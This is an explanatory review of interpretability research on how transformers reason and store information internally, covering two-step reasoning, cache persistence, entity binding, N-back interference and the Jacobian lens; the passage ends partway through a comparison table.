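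Back-patching gave more direct evidence. It copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and lets the model continue, so the model uses some of its layers again. This corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the position. But a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 pairs. The figures therefore measure how many failures extra processing could repair, not how well a practical method would do.

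In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a cause of failure on two-step questions by training an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. The network learned every fact individually, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step questions during training. It eventually answered all new questions that combined two of these practised facts. It also improved when only the second fact was practised, but stayed near chance whenever the second fact was unpractised.

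To succeed, the network had to represent an intermediate answer in the same way whichever fact had led to it. Its failures had to do with the upper layers, which never learned to use the internal pattern for one entity to look up another. When the network recalled a single fact, its lower layers already produced the answer, and the upper layers only converted it into output.

Zhang and colleagues then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that both halves contained the same knowledge. The new network answered all four kinds of question. It still applied eight layers in a row, so the original had enough depth but had stored the second fact in the wrong place.

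This may also explain why, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models fine-tuned on invented facts could not combine two of them silently, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. A real fact occurs in many contexts in the training text, which gives a model more chances to learn it in layers where a second step can use it.

Longer questions fit the step-by-step account less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. With two steps, they found the expected order. But on four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer became readable at the subject's position, at layer 5.6. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later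 layers pick out the relevant one. An answer readable at layer 4 may be little more than an association with words in the question, and they compare it to intuition.

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, calls layer depth the primary bottleneck for silent reasoning. But a network doesn't necessarily need a separate layer for each step, because it can combine steps in parallel. Suppose a text says that A leads to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. One round of processing could join neighbouring links to give A to C and C to E, and the next could join those to give A to E, so four steps would take two rounds and sixteen would take four.

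Transformers often learn to plan fewer steps ahead than their layers allow. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) cites work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers planned at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in one pass, after training on a mix of short and long problems. Models trained on problems that all needed the same number of steps, with feedback only on the final goal, learned much shallower strategies. Failing at two or three steps is therefore poor evidence that a model has too few layers.

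### Writing as external memory

If the model writes "John Lennon" before answering, the name enters the bottom layer like any other text. The model can then use every layer for the second step, identifying Lennon's wife. Researchers call such written reasoning a chain of thought. It works as external memory, like the paper a person uses for long division.

Writing passes on very little at a time. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits, while a residual vector of 6,656 numbers takes up about 106,000 bits at the usual precision of 16 bits each. In return, the token is exact and every layer can use it. (The keys and values from the position where the model worked out the token also remain in the cache, but only for the layers that produced them.)

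Written reasoning should help most on tasks that need many steps in sequence. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested this by comparing short answers with answers that could include up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The gain from reasoning tended to be larger on tasks that the researchers had assigned a greater serial depth (rank correlation 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is modest support because it rests on 15 data points. The short answers contained several tokens, so the models still had more than one pass even without the reasoning.

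Engineers could feed a transformer's final vector back into its first layer in place of a token, which would carry late results back to early layers without putting them into words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that this would greatly increase opaque serial depth if people can't interpret the vectors.

### Information that outlives its tokens

Models that attend only to recent text discard keys and values once they leave the window, but the information in them isn't necessarily lost. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) gave five models a secret code followed by filler text, and kept keys and values for only the latest 512 positions. They then asked for the code and compared each model's scores for four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. As a control, they ran the models afresh on just the last 512 tokens.

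The control scored at chance once the code had left the window. With the retained cache, Muse Glimmer chose the right code 100 per cent of the time just after the code's keys and values had become unavailable. Mistral 7B was right 97 per cent of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 82 per cent, and two Qwen2.5 models 47 and 32 per cent. Later positions had attended to the code while it was still in the window, so their own keys and values could carry information about it.

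Another version of the test used a longer phrase to introduce the code. When that phrase had left the window and the code was the oldest token remaining, the models averaged 95.8 per cent with the retained cache and 40.2 per cent in the control. The cached entry for the code must have included some information about its role in the text, because the token alone didn't identify it as the secret.

In the hardest test, the models first read that the code would follow a certain marker. At least 512 tokens of filler separated this instruction from the marker and the code, so the instruction had left the window before the code appeared. The code then left the window too. Muse Glimmer averaged 62.9 per cent and Mistral 39.9, while the others stayed close to chance. These two models normally use sliding windows, which may have taught them to pass information along, but they differ from the others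 in many other ways. DeLise and Cromelin did not trace which cached entries carried the code, and choosing among four answers requires much less information than reproducing a passage.

Passing information along like this resembles rehearsal, except that it can't continue indefinitely. With a window of W tokens and L layers, the furthest that information can travel is:

maximum distance = L × (W − 1)

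For Muse Glimmer with a 512-token window, the limit is 52 × 511, or 26,572 positions. Every transfer to a later position uses up a layer, so no more transfers are possible after the last layer. A person can repeat a telephone number for as long as they like, but a transformer can do the equivalent only by writing the number out again, which returns it to the bottom layer.

### Silent storage in brains and in the cache

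Neuroscientists long attributed working memory to neurons that keep firing while a person or animal remembers something. In 2008 Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed that synapses could hold an item while the neurons are mostly quiet, which researchers call activity-silent memory. Recent firing briefly strengthens some synapses, so a later burst of general input can revive the same firing pattern. In support of the idea, Nathan Rose and colleagues reported in 2016 that a magnetic pulse to the brain briefly restored a measurable trace of an item that people were remembering but not attending to. The theory is still disputed, partly because the neurons may still be firing, but too weakly for researchers to detect.

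Cached keys and values are similar in that they have no effect until a query matches one of the keys. The comparison with synapses is closest in a simplified form of attention without softmax. If kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value at position j, and q is the current query, the head's result is:

Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ · q) = (Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) q

The sum in brackets on the right is a matrix that changes with every token and multiplies the query as a layer of weights would, so it acts like a set of temporary synapses. An ordinary transformer has to keep each key and value separately because softmax prevents this rearrangement.

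Synaptic changes fade, and new items can disturb old ones, whereas a cached key and value stay the same until the software discards them. A general pulse may be enough to revive a silent memory in the brain, but an attention head needs a query that matches the right key. A transformer can therefore store every item perfectly and still retrieve the wrong one if several have similar keys.

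## How models bind, retrieve and confuse items in their context

Suppose a model reads "Ann has the key, Bob has the cup" and must then say what Bob has. Storing the four concepts Ann, Bob, key and cup isn't enough, because "Ann has the cup, Bob has the key" contains the same four. If the model just added up their directions, both sentences would give the same vector:

Ann + key + Bob + cup = Ann + cup + Bob + key

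The model also has to record who has what, which researchers call the binding problem. It can't get this from its weights, because it may never have read about Ann's key before. Psychologists first studied binding in vision, where people can tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle, although the colours and shapes are the same.

A transformer has a separate vector at each token position, so "key" and "cup" don't have to share one. But to answer a question about Bob, an attention head has to select one of the two positions, and the embedding of "cup" contains nothing about Bob. Earlier layers must have added information that connects "cup" to Bob.

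### Labels for things that belong together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add matching labels to items that belong together. They call these labels binding ID vectors. In the example, the vectors would be:

at "Ann": Ann + p₁   at "key": key + t₁

at "Bob": Bob + p₂   at "cup": cup + t₂

Here p₁ and t₁ are the labels given to the first person and the first thing, regardless of who or what they are. The model retrieves what Bob has by finding the thing whose label is paired with Bob's.

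Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA 30B, an open Meta model, with texts that placed one person in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand. They first estimated t₂ − t₁ by subtracting the activations at the first country from those at the second and averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They then added this difference at the first country and subtracted it at the second. For the key and the cup, the same operation would give:

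key + t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) = key + t₂

cup + t₂ − (t₂ − t₁) = cup + t₁

The text is unchanged, but the cup now has the label that goes with Ann. If the account is right, the model should say that Ann has the cup. The table gives the share of answers that were correct according to the original text:

| Labels swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
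| Those of the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Those of the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of labels reversed nearly all the answers, and swapping both sets restored the original answers because the labels matched again. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, so general damage didn't cause the reversal.

The labels contain more than locations in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that the two people appeared to have swapped places, the answers hardly changed. The labels also behave like points in a space. When two pairs had labels close together, accuracy fell towards 50 per cent, as we would expect if attention heads compare labels by their dot product.

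The same labels work for different subjects. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 80 per cent with labels from a task about fruit and 71 per cent with labels from one about coloured shapes, compared with 88 per cent for the task's own labels and 33 per cent for guessing. It fell to 47 per cent with labels from a task whose attributes were several tokens long. Every large enough model in the Pythia and LLaMA families used binding vectors, but Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task that a model solved by another method.

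### Looking back twice

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a model uses such labels to reach an answer, through a mechanism they call a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position where the model needs the payload. An attention head there uses the pointer as a query to find the matching address and bring back the payload.

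For the question about Bob, this takes two lookbacks:

1. At "cup", the model has stored the address "second person" with the payload "second thing". The question about Bob produces the pointer "second person", which retrieves "second thing".
2. "Second thing" now serves as a pointer. It matches an address at "cup" and retrieves the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues studied this mainly in Llama 3 70B, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one example, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the question is about the second character. A counterpart story reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, so the answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from the counterpart into the original.

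When they copied the vector from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is not the right answer to either story. The vector from those layers must have contained something like "the first drink", which was beer in the original story, because a vector that already contained the word "tea" could not have produced "beer".

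An induction head matches the current token to an earlier copy of it, whereas a lookback matches two copies of a reference, such as an order of mention. Prakash and colleagues suggest that lookbacks are useful because a model processes a story before it receives the question. The model can store addresses next to information that might matter and fetch that information only if the question requires it.

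The evidence comes from 80 two-character examples that the model answered correctly, so it covers only successful retrieval from a very short list. The same mechanism was also found in a larger Llama model and in Qwen2.5 14B. With more characters, order of mention becomes less reliable.

### Three kinds of retrieval

In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger used lists of up to 20 pairs or triples and found that models retrieve items in three ways. In positional retrieval, the model looks for a group by its place in the list, such as second. In lexical retrieval, it looks for the group that contains the word in the question. In reflexive retrieval, it uses a direct pointer to the answer, which an earlier step has already found.

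Normally all three lead to the same item. To separate them, the researchers built pairs of lists in which they lead to different ones:

| Order | Original list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

The first question asks what Tim loves, and the second asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last position from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. If the vector encodes "the second group", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "the group with Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it is a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

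When the list had 20 groups, positional retrieval determined the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. In the middle, the positional signal was spread over several neighbouring groups, and the model often chose an item close to the right one. The lexical and reflexive signals were much sharper. Lexical retrieval dominated when the answer came last in its group, and reflexive retrieval dominated when it came first.

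The reason is that information only flows forwards. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" came before "tea", so nothing about tea can be stored at "Tim". The model has to find the group some other way and then use a pointer to "Tim".

A pointer to "pie" and the word "pie" itself would have the same effect in this test, so the researchers used a second list whose answer, "cod", didn't occur in the original. Copying the vector from the same layer as before didn't produce "cod", because the original list didn't contain the word the pointer referred to. Copying it from the next layer did, which shows that the vector contained a pointer at the first of these layers and the word itself by the next.

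Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula for the score of the item in group i:

score(i) = A × bell curve centred on the positional group + B (if i is the lexical group) + C (if i is the reflexive group)

The bell curve is wider for groups in the middle. Its width and the sizes of A, B and C are fitted to training data from the model. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 is identical. Predictions that used only position, and treated it as exact, scored 0.44, below the 0.5 from giving every item the same probability.

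Nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights mixed the three signals in much the same way. In Gemma 2 2B, adding 10,000 tokens of filler to the list weakened lexical retrieval and almost eliminated positional information for the first half of the list, except for its first group. This may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

### Information that a model stores but can't report

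So far, each position has described one person or thing. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested whether one position can describe two. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits. They then trained probes on the vector at the end of each sentence to identify the traits of all the characters described up to that point.

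The probes identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. Earlier characters' traits were harder to identify, except the first character's. The model represented the current and previous characters' traits in different sets of directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call slots, so "this character is tall" and "the previous character was tall" have largely unrelated patterns. A probe with one set of weights averaged 29.7 per cent accuracy across all characters and positions, while one with two sets averaged 47.0 per cent.

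Bogdan and Lindsey showed, by changing the activations, that the model uses the two slots for different purposes. In a list that includes "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the slot for the previous character contains information about Alice at Bob's tokens. Patching that slot affected the model's answer when it was asked who came after Alice. They also subtracted the slot's direction for Alice's trait and added its direction for the opposite of Bob's trait, which made the model more likely to report that two neighbours had conflicting traits.

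But this slot had almost no effect when the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, or what the tall character was called. Only changes at Alice's tokens, where the current slot described her, altered those answers. A probe could read Alice's height at Bob's tokens, but the model did not use the information there to answer a direct question about her. Bogdan and Lindsey cautiously compare this to blindsight, in which people with certain brain injuries react to objects they say they can't see.

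This is usually harmless, because the model can look back at Alice's tokens. It becomes a problem when one word has to be linked to two people, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." When the model reads "food", it has to link the word to both Alice preparing and Bob consuming.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on questions about such sentences, and several much larger models often failed. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store each link at a different name. A model could score 75 per cent by storing one link for each object and guessing the other, so that score doesn't show that it stored both.

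Two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded most consistently. They may be able to store two links at one position, or they may put the second link at the next token. Bogdan and Lindsey report only these models' answers, and answers alone can't show which method the models use.

### The N-back task

Psychologists have used the N-back task since the 1950s to test working memory. People see a stream of letters and say whether each one is the same as the letter N places earlier. A lure is a letter that appeared recently but at the wrong distance. In this 2-back sequence, the last two letters are lures:

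| Letter | Letter two back | Correct answer | Most recent earlier occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | none | No match | none |
| K | none | No match | none |
| B | B | Match | two back |
| R | K | No match | none |
| K | B | No match | three back |
| K | R | No match | one back |

People get worse as N rises, and they are most likely to wrongly answer "match" on lures, where they remember the letter but confuse its position.

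Language models make similar errors, although their cache keeps every letter. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 open models with 70 million to 14 billion weights on the task: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and four Qwen2.5 models. Each test sequence had 24 letters and four lures, and followed an instruction and three solved examples. The prompt showed the correct answers for earlier letters, so one mistake couldn't lead to another.

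Accuracy would be misleading here, because most letters are not matches and a model could do well by always answering "no match". Gong therefore measured sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = z(share of matches called "match") − z(share of non-matches called "match")

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If a model answers "match" to 80 per cent of matches and 20 per cent of non-matches, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. If it answers "match" equally often to both, d′ is 0.

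Median sensitivity fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. Larger models did better mainly on the easy version, and the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 4.28 at N = 1 but 1.15 at N = 6. At N = 2, the models answered "match" to a median of 79 per cent of lures one place away from the target, compared with 4 per cent of other non-matches.

A model might also fail because it has misunderstood the task. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had models name the letter they were comparing with the current one, which reveals such misunderstandings. According to Gong, they found that weaker models can drift to an easier version of the task. In Gong's own results, answers fitted a different value of N better than the requested one in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at N = 4 or more, so misunderstanding can't explain the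 errors at N = 2.

### Imprecise attention or interference

One of the two main explanations for these errors is that attention is imprecise. If a head scores the target's neighbours nearly as high as the target, much of the head's attention goes to the neighbours. For example, if two neighbours each score 1 less than the target and no other position matters, the target gets 58 per cent of the attention and each neighbour gets 21 per cent. Dongyu Gong and Hantao Zhang proposed this explanation in 2024 for small transformers trained on N-back.

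The second explanation is interference, in which the head finds the right item but traces of other recent letters are mixed into the vector that determines the answer. Hua-Dong Xiong and colleagues argued for this in 2026. Gong reports that they found overlapping letter representations and errors biased towards recent items, and that removing some letter information could improve performance. However, imprecise attention would also bias errors towards neighbouring items, so the bias is consistent with both explanations.

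Gong therefore examined attention on the trials that models got wrong. He used activation patching to find the five heads that mattered most for the task in each model. When a model missed a true match, these heads usually gave the target at least as much attention as its neighbours. They gave it less in a median of 16 per cent of misses at N = 2, 7 per cent at N = 3 and 8 per cent at N = 4. In some of the remaining misses, the heads' output already favoured the wrong answer, while in others it favoured the right answer but later layers lost it.

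The medians hide an important exception. In Qwen2.5-14B, attention was off target on 68 per cent of misses at N = 2 and 51 per cent at N = 3. Disabling the most important heads also harmed this model less than most others, so its answers probably depend on many heads that Gong did not examine. (He excluded GPT-2 Large from the medians because its top heads attended to neither the target nor its neighbours.)

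When models wrongly accepted lures, however, a neighbouring item, usually the lure, received more attention than the target in 91 to 96 per cent of cases. Gong argues that the heads attend to the current letter wherever it occurred, which is at the target on a true match and somewhere else on a lure trial. On this account, attending to the lure is normal behaviour for the heads rather than imprecise attention, and the error is in treating the letter there as a match.

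To reject a lure, a model needs information about how far back the letter appeared. Gong trained probes to distinguish matches from lures using the residual stream at the current letter. He measured success by how often a random match ranked above a random lure, so guessing gives 0.5. At N = 2, the models' own preference for "match" scored a median of 0.63, while the probes scored 1.00 at the best layer. At N = 3, the figures were 0.58 and 0.98.

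The probes also identified a median of 95 per cent of the lures that the models had got wrong at N = 2, and 86 per cent at N = 3. The information was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the output. As with the slot for the previous character in Bogdan and Lindsey's study, a probe could read something that the model barely used in its answer.

### Testing the explanations by intervention

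If imprecise attention causes the errors, sharpening it should reduce them. Gong sharpened attention by dividing the attention scores of the three most important heads by 0.67. In the earlier example, this would raise the target's share of attention from 58 to about 69 per cent.

If interference causes the errors, weakening the other letters should help more. Gong found 19 directions that distinguish the 20 letters in the task. He then halved every earlier letter's component along these directions, except the target's. He tested each model at N = 2, 3 and 4 and excluded two cases where sensitivity was already close to zero, which left 43 cases.

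| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Weaken the letter identity of every other item | +0.60 |
| Remove random directions instead | −0.03 |
| Replace the output of the top ten heads with its average | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads | 0.00 |

Weakening the other letters improved performance in 42 of the 43 cases. Qwen2.5-14B's score at N = 3 rose from 1.60 to 3.38, above the 2.42 it scored at N = 2 without the intervention. At N = 2 and 3, false alarms typically fell from 23 to 9 per cent of non-matches, while the share of matches that models recognised hardly changed. Removing the target's own letter, by contrast, reduced sensitivity by a median of 1.54.

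Gong explains the difference with a simple model. Let S be how strongly the target's letter separates matches from non-matches, B the bias that lures add towards "match", and D and Z the spread due to other letters and to unrelated noise. If we remove a fraction α of the other letters' content, sensitivity becomes:

d′ = (S − (1 − α)B) / √((1 − α)²D² + Z²)

For example, if S = 2, B = 0.5, D = 1 and Z = 0.5, sensitivity is 1.34 without intervention and 2.47 when α is one half. Many heads in many layers can add traces of other letters, so sharpening three heads removes only a small part of D. The formula also predicts that removing all of the other letters' content works best, so Gong's model doesn't explain why the median gain from complete removal was only 0.46.

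The comparison strongly favours interference, but it isn't entirely fair. Weakening every letter except the target effectively marks which item to use. It would also reduce errors caused by imprecise attention, because attending to a weakened neighbour does less damage. And if heads attend to letters that match the current one, sharpening attention may only fix them more firmly on a lure. The case against imprecise attention therefore also depends on the misses, where most models attended to the target but still answered incorrectly.

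Gong also repeated Xiong and colleagues' method, which removes a single direction at the answer positions. This raised sensitivity by a median of 0.11, about a fifth of the increase from weakening all the other letters. Neither method is a practical remedy, and Gong's is less practical still because researchers have to know the target in advance.

### When attention is the limit

Imprecise attention limits a transformer with one attention layer and no residual stream or MLP. Gong trained 300 such networks on N-back, and their average sensitivity fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6.

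These networks can't compare two letters after retrieving them. Suppose attention always takes half of its content from the current letter and half from the target, and the output then assigns a score u to each letter. For the letters A and B, the two possible matches and the two possible non-matches have the same average score:

matches: (A, A) and (B, B) → ½(u(A) + u(B))

non-matches: (A, B) and (B, A) → ½(u(A) + u(B))

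The network cannot determine whether the letters are equal just by attending precisely to the target. It can detect a match only if the match changes where it attends. When Gong made attention independent of the letters, sensitivity fell to almost zero.

Changing softmax so that positions competed less improved these networks' performance and made it decline less steeply with N. But even in these networks, the results contradicted the simplest version of the explanation. How sharply a network distinguished neighbouring positions did not predict its sensitivity or its false alarms on lures, and sharpening attention reduced sensitivity when N was between 1 and 5.

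A second layer removes the limit, because the first layer can copy the target's letter to the current position and the second can then compare the two letters. A model with two layers, a residual stream and learned position codes had a sensitivity between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N. Xiong and colleagues also found that a two-layer transformer can solve the task. Pretrained language models have more than enough layers, so their errors must come from what those layers learned to do in training.

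Interference affects more than letters in a prompt. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (2026) reports that models that process images also had trouble with lures when they had to remember locations on a grid. Many were near chance when the target was two or three steps back, so the study examined lures in the 1-back version. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that older information disrupted retrieval in models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion weights. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the interference grew by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. This decline alone doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that models, much like people, have a limited working-memory capacity, because retrieval errors can occur without any limit on storage.

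### Whether newer models have the same problem

Gong tested models that are old by the standards of October 2026. GPT-2 dates from 2019, Pythia from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and none of the models he tested has more than 14 billion weights. He tested no current frontier model, so his study can't show whether such models still accept lures or, if they do, whether interference is the cause.

Disabling the most important heads did less damage in larger models, and Gong warns that his findings about individual heads may not apply above 14 billion weights. But weakening the other letters helped larger models more, which gives some reason to expect interference in models above that size too. Still, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on sentences that link one word to two people, so some newer models can overcome at least one difficulty with binding that many others could not.

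Newer models can also avoid the problem by reasoning in text before answering. They can restate "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" as two sentences, each with its own "food", or write out the letter two places back before comparing it with the current one. In Gong's main test, the models had to answer "match" or "no match" immediately, so they had to make the comparison in the residual stream.

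## The Jacobian lens, a method for reading intermediate contents

A probe can read an intermediate result such as "spider" from the residual stream only if researchers already know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs no labels. It takes the residual stream vector at a given layer and position and produces a ranked list of the words that the vector tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

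### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose we add a tiny amount to one number in the residual stream at layer n and position t. Every later layer then receives slightly different input, so the final vector changes at position t and, because attention carries information forwards, at later positions too. For tiny changes, the effect is proportional to the size of the change. A table of these proportions is a Jacobian:

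entry in row i, column j = change in number i of the final vector ÷ change in number j of the vector at layer n

For a residual stream of 6,656 numbers, the table has about 44 million entries. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, gives a whole row in one pass, so researchers don't have to change the numbers one at a time.

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, from a collection similar to pretraining data. They averaged the Jacobians over all the texts and over every pair of positions in which t′ is the same as t or later:

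J(n) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(n, t)

A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs, and t′ equals t in only 128 of them, so the average covers much more than the effect on the very next token. The result is one matrix for each layer, which researchers need to compute only once per model. To read a vector h from layer n, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

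lens(h) = softmax(U × norm(J(n) × h))

Here U is the unembedding and norm is the rescaling that comes before it. The matrix J(n) replaces all the layers after n.

Apart from the rescaling, each token's score is the dot product of h with one row of the matrix U × J(n). That row is the token's J-lens direction at layer n. For example, among changes of a given size to the residual stream at that layer, a change along the "spider" direction does the most, on average, to raise the score of "spider", now or later.

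### What averaging adds

A Jacobian for a single text mixes what a pattern generally makes the model more likely to say with what the model is doing with that pattern in that text. In this invented example, researchers push the residual stream slightly towards "spider" in four texts and record how much the scores of four words rise.

| What the text calls for | "spider" | "eight" | "flies" | "web" |
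|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of legs | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The animal's food | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The animal's home | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The animal's name | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the text about legs, the push mainly raises "eight", the word the model is about to output. But "spider" has the highest average, because the push makes that word a little more likely in every text. Averaging over 1,000 texts instead of four shrinks the effects peculiar to one text much further. The texts don't have to be about spiders, since a Jacobian covers changes in every direction, including those unrelated to the text.

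Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed a modified Jacobian for each input instead of averaging over many. In models from six families, this Jacobian reproduced the model's prediction almost exactly. An averaged Jacobian can't do this, because the effect of the later layers changes with the text. It is less accurate on any particular text, but its directions have the same meaning in all of them.

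The details of the calculation seem to matter little. Gurnee and colleagues got fairly similar results when they counted only the effect on the same position, counted only the effect on later positions, held the attention weights fixed, or used medians instead of means. Fixing the attention weights could, however, strengthen the directions' effect on the model's behaviour. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. Ten texts were enough for the J-lens to outperform the two older lenses they compared it with, and more texts improved it modestly.

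Averaging can also hide effects. If a pattern makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero. A Jacobian also measures only the effect of tiny changes. If the input to a ReLU neuron is −1, a tiny increase leaves its output at 0, while an increase of 3 raises it to 2. The J-lens can therefore miss a pattern that matters only when it is strong.

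### The J-space

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its residual stream, so there are more J-lens directions than dimensions. Combining them without restriction could typically reproduce any vector at all, in endlessly many ways, and would reveal nothing about which words a vector is linked to. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, each in a positive amount or zero:

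h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, where no a is negative

The value of k is usually 25 or less, because about 25 directions were found to be active at once. The J-space at a layer is the set of all vectors that such combinations can produce.

The J-space is a union of cones, one for each possible choice of k J-lens directions, so despite its name it is not a linear subspace. A linear subspace, such as a flat plane through the origin, contains the sum of any two of its vectors and the reverse of each one. Suppose there are only two J-lens directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and k is 1. The J-space is then two rays, one along each direction. Adding (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (1, 1), and reversing (1, 0) gives (−1, 0), neither of which is on either ray. When k is 25, the sum of two vectors in the J-space may need 50 directions and so fall outside it.

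To remove the J-space, researchers have to work out how much of each of its directions a vector contains and subtract that amount. They can't do it by deleting neurons, because the J-space isn't a set of neurons.

(Definitions differ slightly. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside reviewer to write, speaks of sparse linear combinations, which would also allow negative amounts. The J-space still wouldn't be a subspace.)

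Most vectors lie outside the J-space, so researchers find the nearest vector inside it and call this the J-space component. The remainder is the non-J-space component. Finding the exact nearest vector would mean checking an enormous number of combinations of directions, so they approximate it with the gradient pursuit algorithm. The words whose directions it selects can differ from those at the top of the lens's list. A vector that points towards "spider" will probably also score highly for "spiders" and "Spider", because their directions are similar. Once the combination includes one of these, adding the others improves the approximation little, so the decomposition usually contains fewer near-duplicates than the list.

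### Exchanging one concept for another

Researchers can also use the directions to change what a vector contains. To replace "spider" with "ant" and leave everything else alone, Gurnee and colleagues use a coordinate swap. A residual stream with only three numbers is enough to show how it works:

v_spider = (1, 0, 0)

v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

h = (2, 0, 5)

The first step is to find how much of each direction h contains. The first two numbers of h are exactly 2 × v_spider + 0 × v_ant, so its coordinates are (2, 0). The swap exchanges them to give (0, 2), and the new vector has 2 × v_ant in place of 2 × v_spider:

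new h = 0 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 5) = (1.2, 1.6, 5)

The third number is still 5 because neither direction uses it. In a real model, thousands of dimensions correspond to this third number.

Dot products would be the wrong way to measure the amounts. The dot product of h with v_ant is 1.2, although h contains no "ant", because the two directions overlap. Swapping the dot products, 2 and 1.2, would leave the vector with 1.2 of "spider" and only 0.8 of "ant". Gurnee and colleagues avoid this by using a pseudoinverse, which finds the combination of the two directions that comes closest to h. If V is the matrix with v_spider and v_ant as its columns, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and σ exchanges two coordinates, the general formula is:

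c = V⁺h

new h = h + α × V(σ(c) − c)

Setting α = 1 gives the swap in the example. Setting α = 2 doubles the change, so the coordinates (2, 0) become (−2, 4) and the vector has a negative "spider" coordinate. Such a vector may be unlike any the model normally produces.

Even an ordinary swap isn't perfectly selective. It preserves everything perpendicular to both directions, but if the direction for a related word such as "web" overlaps with them, the reading for "web" changes too.

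### Comparison with older lenses

The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate vector. This is the same as replacing J(n) with the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so the method assumes that every layer represents words in the same directions as the last one. It works well near the output and worse the earlier the layer. The tuned lens corrects for differences between layers by using a separate matrix and constant for each one, trained to predict the model's final output.

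Gurnee and colleagues compared the three methods on six kinds of prompt, including two-step questions, arithmetic, rhyming couplets and text with typos. In each case the model had to work out a known word that was in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They chose the position to read in advance and checked how high the word ranked at any layer. They also removed each lens's direction for the word and measured how much the model's output changed.

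| Test | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the intermediate word | Second | Last | Best on all six kinds of prompt |
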